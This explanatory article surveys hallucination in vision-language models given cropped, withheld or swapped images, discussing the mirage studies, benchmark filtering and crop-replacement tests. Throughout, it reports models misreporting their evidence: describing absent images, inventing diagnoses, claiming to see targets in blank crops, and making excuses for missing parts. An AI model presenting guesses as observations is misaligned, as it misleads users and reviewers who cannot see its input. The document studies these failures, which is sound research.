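# Hallucination in vision-language models when the visual input is partial or truncated

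## What a partial visual input is, and what it means to overstate it

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. People use these models to caption photographs, read invoices, describe medical scans and operate software from screenshots. The visual input is often partial, meaning that it lacks something the question or task needs. For example, someone may crop a photo too tightly, a thumb may cover the signature on a form, or a video may stop before the outcome. A partial input is truncated when the missing part lies beyond the edge of the picture, or before the start or after the end of the video.

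Models often answer partial inputs as though nothing were missing, and the answer then claims more than the picture shows. This is hard to spot afterwards from the text alone. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) points out that a radiology report or an invoice field, if it is checked at all, is checked by a person or program that did not see the model's input.

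### How an image reaches the language model

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text that the model turns into vectors (lists of numbers). An image has to be converted into a similar form before a language model can use it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book, describes the usual method. A visual encoder divides the image into small squares called patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels each. It flattens each patch into a row of numbers and projects that row onto a vector. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, then mixes information between the vectors to produce visual tokens, each of which carries information about its own patch and its surroundings.

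They do not yet fit the language model. A connecting module, as Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, explain, aligns them with the vectors that the language model uses for words. In some designs this module is a single linear layer. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. If *v* stands for the visual tokens and *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁ for the question and the answer so far, the model draws the next token from the probability distribution

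p(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁, *v*).

The image and the wording both affect the probability of each word the model generates. A word can become likely because the image patches show what it describes, or because the question and the model's training make it likely, and the finished sentence reads the same in both cases.

When an image is cropped, the encoder still receives a complete rectangle of patches, with nothing to mark where the original picture continued. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude models receive no metadata from images, and OpenAI tells developers that its models do not process metadata or original file names. So a model has to work out from the content that something is missing, perhaps from a line of print cut off by the edge.

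### Where content gets lost

Some of the loss occurs because an object blocks the camera's view or the user crops the image. Anthropic advises against cropping out key context just to enlarge the text, which is an easy mistake with documents.

Software between the user and the model removes more of the image. Claude reads images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each model limits how many it accepts. A screenshot of 3840 by 2160 pixels exceeds every model's limit, so the software shrinks it to 2576 by 1449 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later models, and to 1456 by 819 for all other Claude models. The smaller copy has about a seventh of the original pixels, and letters that were 20 pixels tall are less than 8 pixels tall in it. In a worked example from Anthropic, the lower limit also reduces an A4 page from 1075 by 1520 pixels to 924 by 1307. The amount lost depends on the developer's settings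 as well as on the model. By default, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would take the same screenshot at full size, but its low-detail setting fits every image within 512 by 512 pixels.

With video, most of the footage never reaches the model. Google's documentation says its Gemini models sample one frame per second by default and cautions that this may miss details in rapid motion. If an event lasts *d* seconds, the frames are *g* seconds apart, and the event starts at a random moment relative to the frames, the chance that no frame captures it is 1 − *d*/*g* when *d* is shorter than *g*. At one frame per second, the model therefore misses a half-second event half the time. At one frame every two seconds, which Google gives as an example of a custom setting, the chance of a miss rises to three quarters. If a clip contains four half-second events at unrelated moments, the chance that the default rate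 captures all four is one in sixteen.

Even when sampling catches a half-second event, it captures only one frame of it. That frame may show a hand on a glass but not whether the hand is lifting the glass or putting it down. Some newer Gemini models can instead select which stretches of the video to load and at what frame rate. This removes the fixed spacing between frames, but any footage the model doesn't load remains unseen.

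Sometimes the model receives no image. *Mirage*, a Stanford University study (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), lists cases in which an image fails to upload, a programming interface omits it, or it drops out inside a larger automated workflow. The model can also receive the wrong image, such as another patient's scan or an outdated screenshot.

In several of these cases the user doesn't know that the input is partial. Someone who uploads a whole video and asks about a quick gesture has, as far as they know, supplied the evidence. An answer therefore has to be judged against the input the model received after shrinking and sampling, not the user's original file.

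### Truth and grounding

A claim is grounded if the input shown to the model supports it. A detail is hallucinated if the model reports seeing it but that input does not support it, even if the detail is true of the full scene.

The distinction between faithfulness and factuality comes from research on text. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) counts a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the source document. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source provided and factuality as truth about the world. An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a model reads a passage that gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the passage.

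In an invented example, a customer photographs a café receipt, but the photo cuts off the bottom. It shows the date, 3 March, and three lines: two coffees for 6.40, a sandwich for 6.50 and a cake for 4.10. The missing part lists a service charge of 1.70 and a total of 18.70. The till's clock runs a day slow, so the purchase took place on 4 March. A model given this photo could make any of the following claims.

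| Invented example | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **The photo supports the claim** | "The two coffees cost 6.40." | "The customer bought these on 3 March." |
| **The photo does not support the claim** | "The total at the bottom is 18.70." | "The total at the bottom is 17.00." |

The claim that the total is 18.70 is an awkward case because it matches the paper when the customer checks. A model could reach it by adding up the visible prices and then adding a customary ten per cent. But the model has still described a printed line that lay outside the photo, just as a model that answers 17.00 has.

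The guessed total is good enough for a user who only wants the total on this receipt, but the same guess would be wrong at a café that adds no service charge. The model would state the wrong figure just as confidently, and the user couldn't tell from the answer that it was guessed rather than read. Scoring answers only for correctness would count the lucky guess as a correct reading of the image.

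The wrong date is a different kind of failure, because the model correctly read what was in the image, but that content was misleading. Truncation can cause the same kind of failure. If the photo cut off a refund for the cake, an accurate reading of the visible part would still give a wrong idea of what the customer paid. Better grounding does not prevent these errors.

An image can support a statement even if the statement's words don't appear in it. The summarization paper accepts paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the source. By the same rule, "the visible items come to 17.00" is grounded because it follows from the visible prices. The total can't be inferred, because there may be more charges past the edge of the image. Many cases are less clear, such as half of a printed word or a sleeve at the border of the frame, and studies differ in which outputs they label as supported.

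### Inference, observation and abstention

A model that receives the cropped receipt can report what is visible, which is three items that add up to 17.00. It can infer what is hidden and mark the inference, by answering that the photo stops above the total and that a ten per cent service charge would bring it to 18.70. Or it can state that the total at the bottom is 18.70. The marked guess and the unmarked statement give the same number based on the same evidence, but the unmarked statement misreports where the number came from. Ahmed and colleagues call reporting only what was observed "honesty in its narrowest sense", and a marked guess meets that standard.

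*VIBE* (2025), a paper on whether models can read emotions in video, makes a related distinction between a directly observable visual cue, such as a smile, and an interpretation of it, such as happiness. In the paper's example, a smile together with tears and a down-turned mouth indicates sadness. If a crop removed the eyes, the smile would still be an accurate observation, but a model that inferred happiness from it would be wrong.

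A model can abstain instead of guessing, either by declining to answer or by saying that the input does not show what the user asks about. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention in language models, treats abstention as a spectrum that includes partial abstention, where the model says it cannot answer and then offers a supposition. The marked guess about the service charge is an example. The survey does not count ignoring or reframing the question as abstention. This matters for partial inputs because a model that answers the question about the total with an accurate list of the items invents nothing, but does not tell the customer that the total is missing.

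The trigger for abstention is less settled than the definition. A common approach in machine learning, selective prediction, has the model decline when its answer is likely to be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues want it to decline when the input does not support an answer, even if its guess is likely to be right. In a city where every café adds ten per cent, 18.70 would nearly always be right, so a threshold on expected correctness would allow that answer, but a rule based on support would not. The support rule suits anyone who needs to know what the picture showed. Its danger is false abstention, since a model that declined every question would never hallucinate but would be useless. False abstention means declining although the input does support an answer, as when the model refuses to give the price of the coffees.

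### Between hallucination and mirage

Asadi and colleagues use "hallucination" only for invented detail about an input that exists, such as an extra object in a photo the user sent. They use "mirage" for when a model describes an image that doesn't exist, without any sign of doubt. The frontier models they tested did this more than 60% of the time on average. A mirage constructs a false "epistemic frame", or shared assumption about what evidence is available, while a hallucination fills in ungrounded details within a valid one. A mirage may contain no false statements about the world, because a guess about an absent X-ray can match the patient.

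Ahmed and colleagues extend the term "mirage" to blank and wrong images. The Stanford definition would not strictly apply to a black square, which is literally an image, but the model behaves the same way. In this wider sense, a mirage is an answer given as if the visual evidence were present when the image is absent, blank or the wrong one.

Partial inputs sit between the two. The photo of the receipt is real and it is the right photo, so an invented pot of tea among the items would be a plain hallucination. For the total, though, the model has no more evidence than it would have with no photo. If the lower edge of the crop moved up one line at a time, a wrong total would be a hallucination when the whole receipt was in view, and any total would be a mirage once nothing was left. No particular line marks the change, and whether the model has evidence depends on which line the question is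 about.

Partial inputs are easy to miss because they fall between the two. A check for a missing or mismatched image lets the cropped receipt pass. Liu and colleagues define hallucination as a contradiction between the visual input and the text, but a check for contradictions also lets the receipt pass, because a total of 18.70 contradicts nothing in the photo.

*Distorted or Fabricated?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hallucination in video models, also starts from contradiction, but its category of content fabrication fits partial inputs better. The category covers claims without visual support in the "current observation window", the stretch of video that the model has in view. The survey's example is the claim that a person is standing up. This claim is a distortion if the video shows the person sitting down, and a fabrication if it shows no movement between sitting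 and standing. By this rule, the claim is a fabrication if the clip stops while the person is still seated, even if the person stood up a second later. In most studies of partial inputs, a second model, called a judge model, classifies the answers under distinctions like these.

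## Tests in which the image is withheld

Withholding the image entirely is the limiting case of partial input. It makes mirages easy to count because no visual detail in the answer can have support, whereas people can disagree about what a cropped photo supports. A missing image should also be the easiest case for a model to detect because, unlike a cropped photo, it produces no visual tokens.

### Questions without their images

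Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 open-ended questions about images and sent them to models with no image attached. The test set, Phantom-0, has ten questions for each of 20 kinds of image, including chest X-rays, histology slides, newspapers, floor plans and satellite views. The researchers gave no other instructions and no hint that the image was missing, except that they added "Answer based on the image" to the few questions that also make sense without one, such as a question about the phase of the moon.

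GPT-5 judged the responses and counted as a mirage any that neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed doubt. The GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 families, all released in 2025, were among the models with average mirage rates above 60%, and some newer versions had higher rates than their predecessors. With 200 questions, a rate of 60% has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way, so the average is fairly reliable. Comparisons between kinds of image are much less reliable because a single response changes a category's rate by ten points.

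The answers are specific but differ from model to model. GPT-5 answered "kidney" when asked which tissue a slide showed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "heart muscle", and each gave suitable details. Gemini 3 Pro described a newspaper as Spanish and supplied the text of its masthead, but answered "Chinese" when allowed less thinking. It also gave the number of a Texas license plate and put the size of a crowd at exactly ninety-eight people. Comparing two such answers would show that something was wrong, but a user normally gets only one.

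Small changes to the prompt raised the mirage rates further. In one run, the researchers added an instruction common in model testing, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data," and most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction is meant to keep answers close to the image, but here it made models more likely to answer as if an image were present.

In another run, each question began with "Number of attachments: 1", and mirage rates again rose sharply. This line is false, so the run partly measures whether a model relies on the prompt over its own input. Real software can create the same contradiction, for example by writing the attachment count into the message and then losing the file. The companies' consumer apps normally report a missing image more often than the same models do when developers call them directly, but with the line added, the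 apps produced mirages at similar rates.

### Invented diagnoses

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image that they had not sent and to give a final diagnosis. The requests covered five kinds of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They sent each request 200 times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the model's random choices.

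"Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common results. "No diagnosis" covered refusals, empty answers and replies that noticed the missing image. But diagnoses of disease together outnumbered both, and they included melanoma, carcinoma and a kind of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a photo of a mole fails to upload, the user could get an urgent warning about a cancer that the model made up.

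The skew towards disease is clear for these requests, but it may depend on their wording. Each request said an image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", and all 200 repetitions for a given kind of image used the same sentence. On Phantom-0, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported detailed signs of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, when asked to look for them, but GPT-5 described clear lungs and no acute abnormality when asked to interpret a chest X-ray and report anything abnormal. A count of invented diseases omits false all-clears, which can do as much harm as false alarms.

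### Developers' tests and strict answer formats

OpenAI ran a similar test on its own models and got a much lower rate for GPT-5. It used CharXiv, a set of benchmark questions about charts in scientific papers, and removed all the charts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a deception rate of 0.87 for the older model o3 and 0.09 for GPT-5's reasoning version, which works through a problem in text before answering. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), describes the same result as confident answers about non-existent images and gives o3's rate as 86.7%.

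Training explains part of the gap between 9% and the Stanford figure of over 60%. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do the task. The CharXiv test resembles that training more closely than Phantom-0, which consists of short everyday questions on many subjects. The settings also differ, since the Stanford team also ran GPT models with reasoning switched off.

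The two teams also counted different responses. OpenAI counted those that a classifier labelled deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions, while the Stanford team counted every response that neither acknowledged the missing image nor expressed doubt. A general explanation of how to read a chest X-ray, with no claim to have seen one, would be a mirage under the Stanford rule but probably not deceptive under OpenAI's. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require running the same model at the same setting on both sets of questions, with one judge.

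GPT-5's improvement did not fully carry over to a later model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5.2's reasoning version was more likely than earlier models to invent answers when images were missing. OpenAI traced this partly to prompts with strict output rules, such as "Only output an integer". A model can't follow that rule and also explain that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the rule.

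In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) found that an open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, refused some types of question far more often than others when the images were withheld. Their benchmark has 1,300 questions, each about two photos of the same place. A model has to count objects across the photos, decide whether the photos contradict each other, or say which of two objects is nearer to a third. The researchers removed the photos and counted a refusal only when a model explicitly said that it could not answer without them. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 consistency questions and 293 of the 300 spatial ones, but only 21 of the 700 counting questions. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused.

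Gemma can recognize that an image is missing, but it almost always answers the counting questions anyway. A strict answer format alone can't be the reason, because all three prompts specify one. Only the counting prompt also forbids an explanation ("Reply with only one integer and no explanation"). That may be why Gemma answers, which would fit OpenAI's account of GPT-5.2. But this is a guess about one model, because the counting task also differs from the others in other ways, and Suhas and colleagues did not test the wording separately.

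Accuracy scores don't show whether a model is answering questions about photos it never received. Gemma was the only one of the four models that pointed out the missing photos, and it scored 1.7% on the spatial questions. The other three never refused to answer and scored between 54.7% and 63.7% without the photos.

### Right answers without images

Asadi and colleagues also measured how often answers given without an image are correct. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical, first with the images and then with the same prompts and no images. They call the second condition mirage mode and define a mirage score for each model and benchmark:

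mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%.

Without the image, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

The prompts in these runs required an answer, usually by telling the model to select exactly one option. The mirage score therefore measures how often a forced answer is right, and a model that would abstain if allowed gets no credit for that. The prompts also named the benchmark. In a separate check on two medical benchmarks, naming the benchmark raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that models have learned the patterns of public benchmarks, or some of the test questions, from their training data.

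Random guessing gives a baseline mirage score well above zero. On a balanced set of yes/no questions, guessing is right 50% of the time. If a model is right 80% of the time with images, guessing without them gives a mirage score of 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. The same calculation gives 31% for questions with four options and 25% for questions with five. One of the six benchmarks, the radiology set VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions, so a model can get a high mirage score on it by guessing, even if the questions contain no hidden clues.

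One way to correct for this is to subtract the chance rate *c* from both accuracies. If *a*₀ is the accuracy without images and *a*₁ the accuracy with them, the share of above-chance performance that remains without images is (*a*₀ − *c*) ÷ (*a*₁ − *c*). Asadi and colleagues report enough counts to calculate this share for three models on three benchmarks: MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions) and MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects). The chance rates in the table assume five answer options for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM and four for MMMU-Pro, as the paper describes them.

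| Benchmark (chance rate) | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
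| MMMU-Pro (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The correction lowers every score, but all nine stay well above zero, so the models get many answers from the text of the questions, from memory or from both.

The table also conflicts with one of Asadi and colleagues' main claims, that accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them in every pairing of model and benchmark. This is equivalent to a mirage score above 50%, which is almost guaranteed on any yes/no benchmark. Yet Gemini 3 Pro's mirage score is below 50% on both medical benchmarks in the table. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. The table's counts come from the paper's account of its filtering method, so they may be from a different run than the claim, but the paper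 does not explain the difference.

Even a corrected score shows only how well a model can do without the image, not how much it uses the image when it has one. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, a news report on the study, took a score of 70% to 80% to mean that the image contributed only the remaining 20% to 30%. But if a question gives a patient's age, symptoms and history, and these point to the same diagnosis as the scan, a model could get the answer from either source. Removing the scan would then leave its accuracy unchanged even if it normally relied on the scan. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

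Refusals distort the score as well. On the consistency questions in OneScene-Bench, LLaVA-OneVision-2 answered yes every time, with or without the photos. It scored 50% in both cases, so its mirage score was 100%. Gemma did no better than chance with the photos, scoring 50.3%, but without them it refused every question and scored 0%. Its mirage score was therefore 0%, which makes it look completely reliant on the images.

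### Guessing on request

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this guess mode with mirage mode, using GPT-5.1 on the three benchmarks in the table. For guess mode, they added to the prompt that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23 subjects, guess mode did better in five, and they tied in two. If the two modes were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

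The researchers infer that the model works in two ways. When it is told the image is missing, it reasons cautiously from the obvious clues. When it behaves as if the image were there, it also uses patterns that people can't easily spot. The fall in accuracy is consistent with this, but the added instruction revealed that the image was missing, told the model to rely on its knowledge, and asked it to write down a reason. Any of these could affect accuracy. A run that only revealed that the image was missing would help narrow down the cause. Whatever the cause, a designer who screens questions in guess mode will keep some that the same model can answer without the image.

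A model can sometimes answer questions about images well using only patterns in the questions. ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot accept images, on 100,000 of the public questions and answers. On a private test set, it outperformed every frontier model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the answers before fine-tuning.

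The result is strong evidence against the benchmark, because a model can only score well without images if the questions give the answers away. It is weaker evidence about the radiologists and larger models. The small model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same type, practice the radiologists did not have. Suppose, hypothetically, that the correct option tended to be slightly longer. The small model would have learned to favor longer options, while a radiologist would have been looking at the X-ray. The result also does not show that larger models use such patterns to answer ReXVQA questions when they have the X-ray.

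### Removing the questions that models can guess

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. It runs every model being compared without images, removes each question that at least one model answered correctly, and then tests the models with images on the remaining questions. When they applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

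A single correct answer is enough for B-Clean to remove a question, so much of that removal would happen by luck. A random guesser with five options is wrong 80% of the time, so three independent guessers are all wrong on 0.8³, or about 51%, of the questions. B-Clean would remove the other 49% even from a benchmark whose questions contained no clues. With four options, it would remove 58%. The researchers call the removed questions "compromised", though some may only have been answered correctly by luck.

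If particular questions can be answered from their text alone, the three models should tend to succeed on the same ones, and the filter should keep more questions than it would if their successes were independent. It kept 428 questions on MMMU-Pro, compared with about 251 expected under independence, and 514 on MedXpertQA-MM, compared with 354. On MicroVQA it kept 240, compared with 219, so the models' successes there barely cluster. The models beat chance on MicroVQA without images, but these counts give little reason to think that the filter found a distinct group of bad questions.

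MicroVQA also shows the largest drop after filtering. With images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% on the full benchmark but 15.4% (37 of 240) on the filtered one. Random choice among five options would give about 48 correct answers. The shortfall is small enough that luck could explain some of it, but even a model that gained nothing from the images should not score below chance.

Selection can explain this, because the filter keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. Some of these will have wording that points to a wrong option, and the model may choose that option again when it has the image. Such questions therefore make up a larger share of the filtered set than of the original.

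It also discards questions on which the image helped. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the original 1,042 questions correctly with images, and 604 of those were among the ones removed. Without images, it answered 456 correctly. So on at least 148 of the removed questions, GPT-5.1 was wrong without the image and right with it. These questions were removed because one of the Gemini models had answered them correctly without images.

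Asadi and colleagues caution that B-Clean scores are only good for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. Even those comparisons are uncertain. They report that filtering changed the ranking on two of the three benchmarks, but in both cases only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. The new order depends on about five questions on MMMU-Pro and about ten on MedXpertQA-MM, where the two models were only 0.4 points apart before filtering.

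Results on the filtered MMMU-Pro are good evidence that the models use images. None of the three models had answered any of the 428 remaining questions correctly from the text alone. With the images restored, they answered between 67% and 73% correctly, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

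## Tests that remove or crop part of a still image

Models that use an image can still describe things it doesn't show. Researchers test for this by altering the part of the image that a question is about and checking whether the answer changes. They erase part of an object, black out or blur a region, or replace a close-up the model requested. These tests are more like cropping a photo than withholding the whole image is, but they are harder to score because the rest of the image may still support the original answer.

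### Familiar objects with a part missing

In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited 118 photos of familiar objects to remove a part that people would expect to see, such as the horizontal stabilizer on an airplane's tail. They used an AI image editor for most of the edits and an eraser tool for the rest, and people discarded edits that had failed or looked unnatural. The researchers then asked ten models to write out their reasoning and choose whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

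The models chose one of the two "visible" options 93% to 98% of the time on the unedited photos, so they usually recognize parts that are present. They correctly chose "not visible" only 44% to 75% of the time on the edited photos.

| Model | Original photos: found the part | Edited: "clearly visible" | Edited: "hard to see" | Edited: "not visible" (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.9% | 22.9% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
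| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96.6% | 27.1% | 2.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 24.6% | 16.9% | 58.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8% | 32.2% | 9.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 25.4% | 16.9% | 57.6% |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1% | 46.6% | 0.8% | 52.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9% | 26.3% | 24.6% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1% | 29.7% | 22.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 51.7% | 0.8% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 16.1% | 39.8% | 44.1% |

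Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest correct answers but was the least likely to call a missing part clearly visible. In most of its errors, it answered that the part was "hard to see". Qwen 3.5 Flash had a similar score but called the missing part clearly visible in more than half of the photos. An inspector may look again at a part reported as hard to see, but probably won't if it is reported as clearly visible.

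Claude also had the highest score on the original photos. A model that tends to answer "visible" scores higher on the originals and lower on the edited photos, so some of the spread between models may reflect this bias rather than visual ability. Averaging the two scores removes much of this effect, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still averages 85% and Claude 71%.

With 118 photos, a score near 50% has a sampling error of about nine percentage points either way. Chance can't explain the 31-point gap between the best and worst models, but the order of the eight models between 44% and 59% is unreliable. The researchers also picked the photos by hand, so the error rates don't estimate how often models make these mistakes with ordinary pictures. Guo and colleagues describe the set as a way to show that the problem exists, not to rank models.

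Traces of the editing may have influenced the answers. A faint outline where the part used to be could lead a model to choose "hard to see", and an odd patch could signal that something had been removed. The study had no control photos with an equally large edit to an irrelevant area, so the size of either effect is unknown.

An erased stabilizer also differs from one cropped out of the frame. The edited photo shows a bare tail, so a model can see that the stabilizer is missing, whereas a photo cropped before the tail gives no evidence either way. The erasure test therefore measures whether a model contradicts what the picture shows, while a crop tests whether it fills in what the picture leaves out. The question's wording narrows this difference, because "not visible" would be the right answer in both cases.

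Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to learned expectations, since airplanes in training photos nearly always have all their parts. As evidence, they cite the scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Flash, which were 86.0% and 75.6% on RH-Bench, an earlier hallucination benchmark, but 70.3% and 47.5% on the new benchmark. However, the two benchmarks use different pictures and questions. A more direct test would erase an expected object and an unexpected one from the same photo, such as an airplane's stabilizer and a suitcase on the runway.

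### Excuses, tools and longer reasoning

Some models wrote that the missing part was hidden behind something or outside the frame, and others described features of a part that wasn't there. One model used a cropping tool to zoom in on an airplane's tail. The close-up clearly showed that the horizontal stabilizer was missing, but the model wrote that the crop had cut it off.

Framing and occlusion can hide parts of objects in real photos, so a model is right to consider them. But a part that is out of frame or behind something is still not visible, so neither excuse justifies the model's answer. Guo and colleagues give examples of these excuses but don't count how often they occur.

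The researchers gave three models, including the one in that case, tools for cropping, adjusting brightness and contrast, and converting the picture to pure black and white. With the tools, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 70.3% to 75.2% and Qwen 3.5 Flash from 47.5% to 51.7%, while Qwen 3.5 Plus stayed at 48.3%. Both increases are within sampling error.

The researchers also gave all ten models the result of a simulated object detector, which always reported that it had not detected the part. Averaged over the models, correct answers rose from 56% to 66% when the result came before the first answer, and to 64% when it came afterwards and the model answered again. The timing made a larger difference for some models. Claude scored 57.6% with the result beforehand and 48.3% with it afterwards, while Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 66.1% and 73.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 82.2%, when it received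 the result after its first answer. The two averages are so close that answering first seems to have mattered little overall, although Guo and colleagues see confirmation bias in models that kept their first answer.

A model can be right to ignore a detector. Guo and colleagues ran a real one, OWLv2, on the same photos. At its default setting, it failed to find the part in 84% of the edited photos, but also in 53% of the originals, where the part was present. If the part is equally likely to be present or missing, a "not detected" from OWLv2 should raise the probability that it is missing from 50% to only about 61%. The simulated detector was meant to be perfect, but it reported low confidence, which a model could interpret as uncertainty. The study also didn't give models a false "not detected" for the original photos, so its results don't show whether a model looked again or deferred to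 the tool.

More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2. It was correct on 65.3% of the edited photos with no reasoning, 66.1% at low effort and 57.6% at the two highest settings. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174). Guo and colleagues conclude that the errors hardly depend on reasoning effort, but 118 photos are too few to rule out a loss of several percentage points. The type of error changed more. Between no reasoning and the highest setting, wrong answers of "clearly visible" fell from 31 to 24, and wrong answers of "hard to see" rose from 10 to 26.

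### Close-ups that do not show the target

Some models routinely request a crop of the image while answering, receive it as an additional picture and continue reasoning. A user can inspect the crop to see what the answer is based on, but only if the model reports the crop accurately. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three such models, DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV, all built from the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

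The questions came from V*, a visual search benchmark with annotations marking the location of each question's target. The researchers let each model run until it requested its first crop, then replaced that crop with one centered on the target, a random crop without the target, or a plain gray or black image. A judge model read the next response and decided whether the tested model claimed that the target was visible. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 95.6% of the replaced crops they labelled.

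| Model | Denied a target that was in the crop | Claimed a target in a random crop | Claimed a target in a gray image | Claimed a target in a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

DeepEyes claimed to see the target whatever the crop contained. CodeV made few false claims, but it also denied most of the targets that were present. Across the target and random crops, DeepEyes was right 50% of the time and CodeV 55%, so neither did much better than guessing. FaithTwI, which the researchers trained on questions where a close-up helps, had low rates of both false claims and missed targets.

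These models still had the whole photo, so a false claim about the crop isn't necessarily a false claim about the scene. If DeepEyes receives a black square and replies that the cart is green, the cart may well be green, and the full photo may show it. The error is presenting the crop as the evidence. DeepEyes scored 81.8% on V* with its cropping tool and 83.8% without it, so the crops weren't improving its answers.

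DeepEyes stated or implied an answer before requesting a crop on 88.0% of questions, and its final answer was the same on 95.2% of those. In one example, it wrote that a cart was green and chose that option before zooming in. Answering early doesn't explain PixelReasoner's behavior, since it settled on an answer beforehand on only 21.8% of questions.

Crops that miss the target are also common in ordinary use. Annotators found the target in 66% of DeepEyes's own first crops and 52% of PixelReasoner's. When the crop showed the wrong region, DeepEyes continued as if the target were there in 91% of cases and PixelReasoner in 85%. CodeV requested another crop in 76% of such cases, but it also kept zooming when the crop was right, so its retries don't show that it had checked the crop for the target.

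*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* let models reason about an image, then replaced the whole image with a similar-looking one that had a different meaning. The three model families tested, Qwen3-VL, Kimi-VL and ERNIE-VL, overwhelmingly missed the swap, even though models often write phrases that suggest a second look while reasoning, such as "let me check the figure again". Accuracy fell by up to 60%.

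### When an unchanged answer is evidence of guessing

Suppose someone blacks out the price of the coffees on the full café receipt, leaving the other prices, the service charge and the total visible, and asks a model what the coffees cost. A model that answers 6.40 may have subtracted the other amounts from the total, in which case its answer is grounded in the image even though the printed price is hidden. The same answer would have no support in the customer's cropped photo, which lacks the total.

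If a model's answer stays the same after part of an image is removed, this shows reliance on expectation only if the rest of the image does not support the answer. If the rest does support it, keeping the answer is correct.

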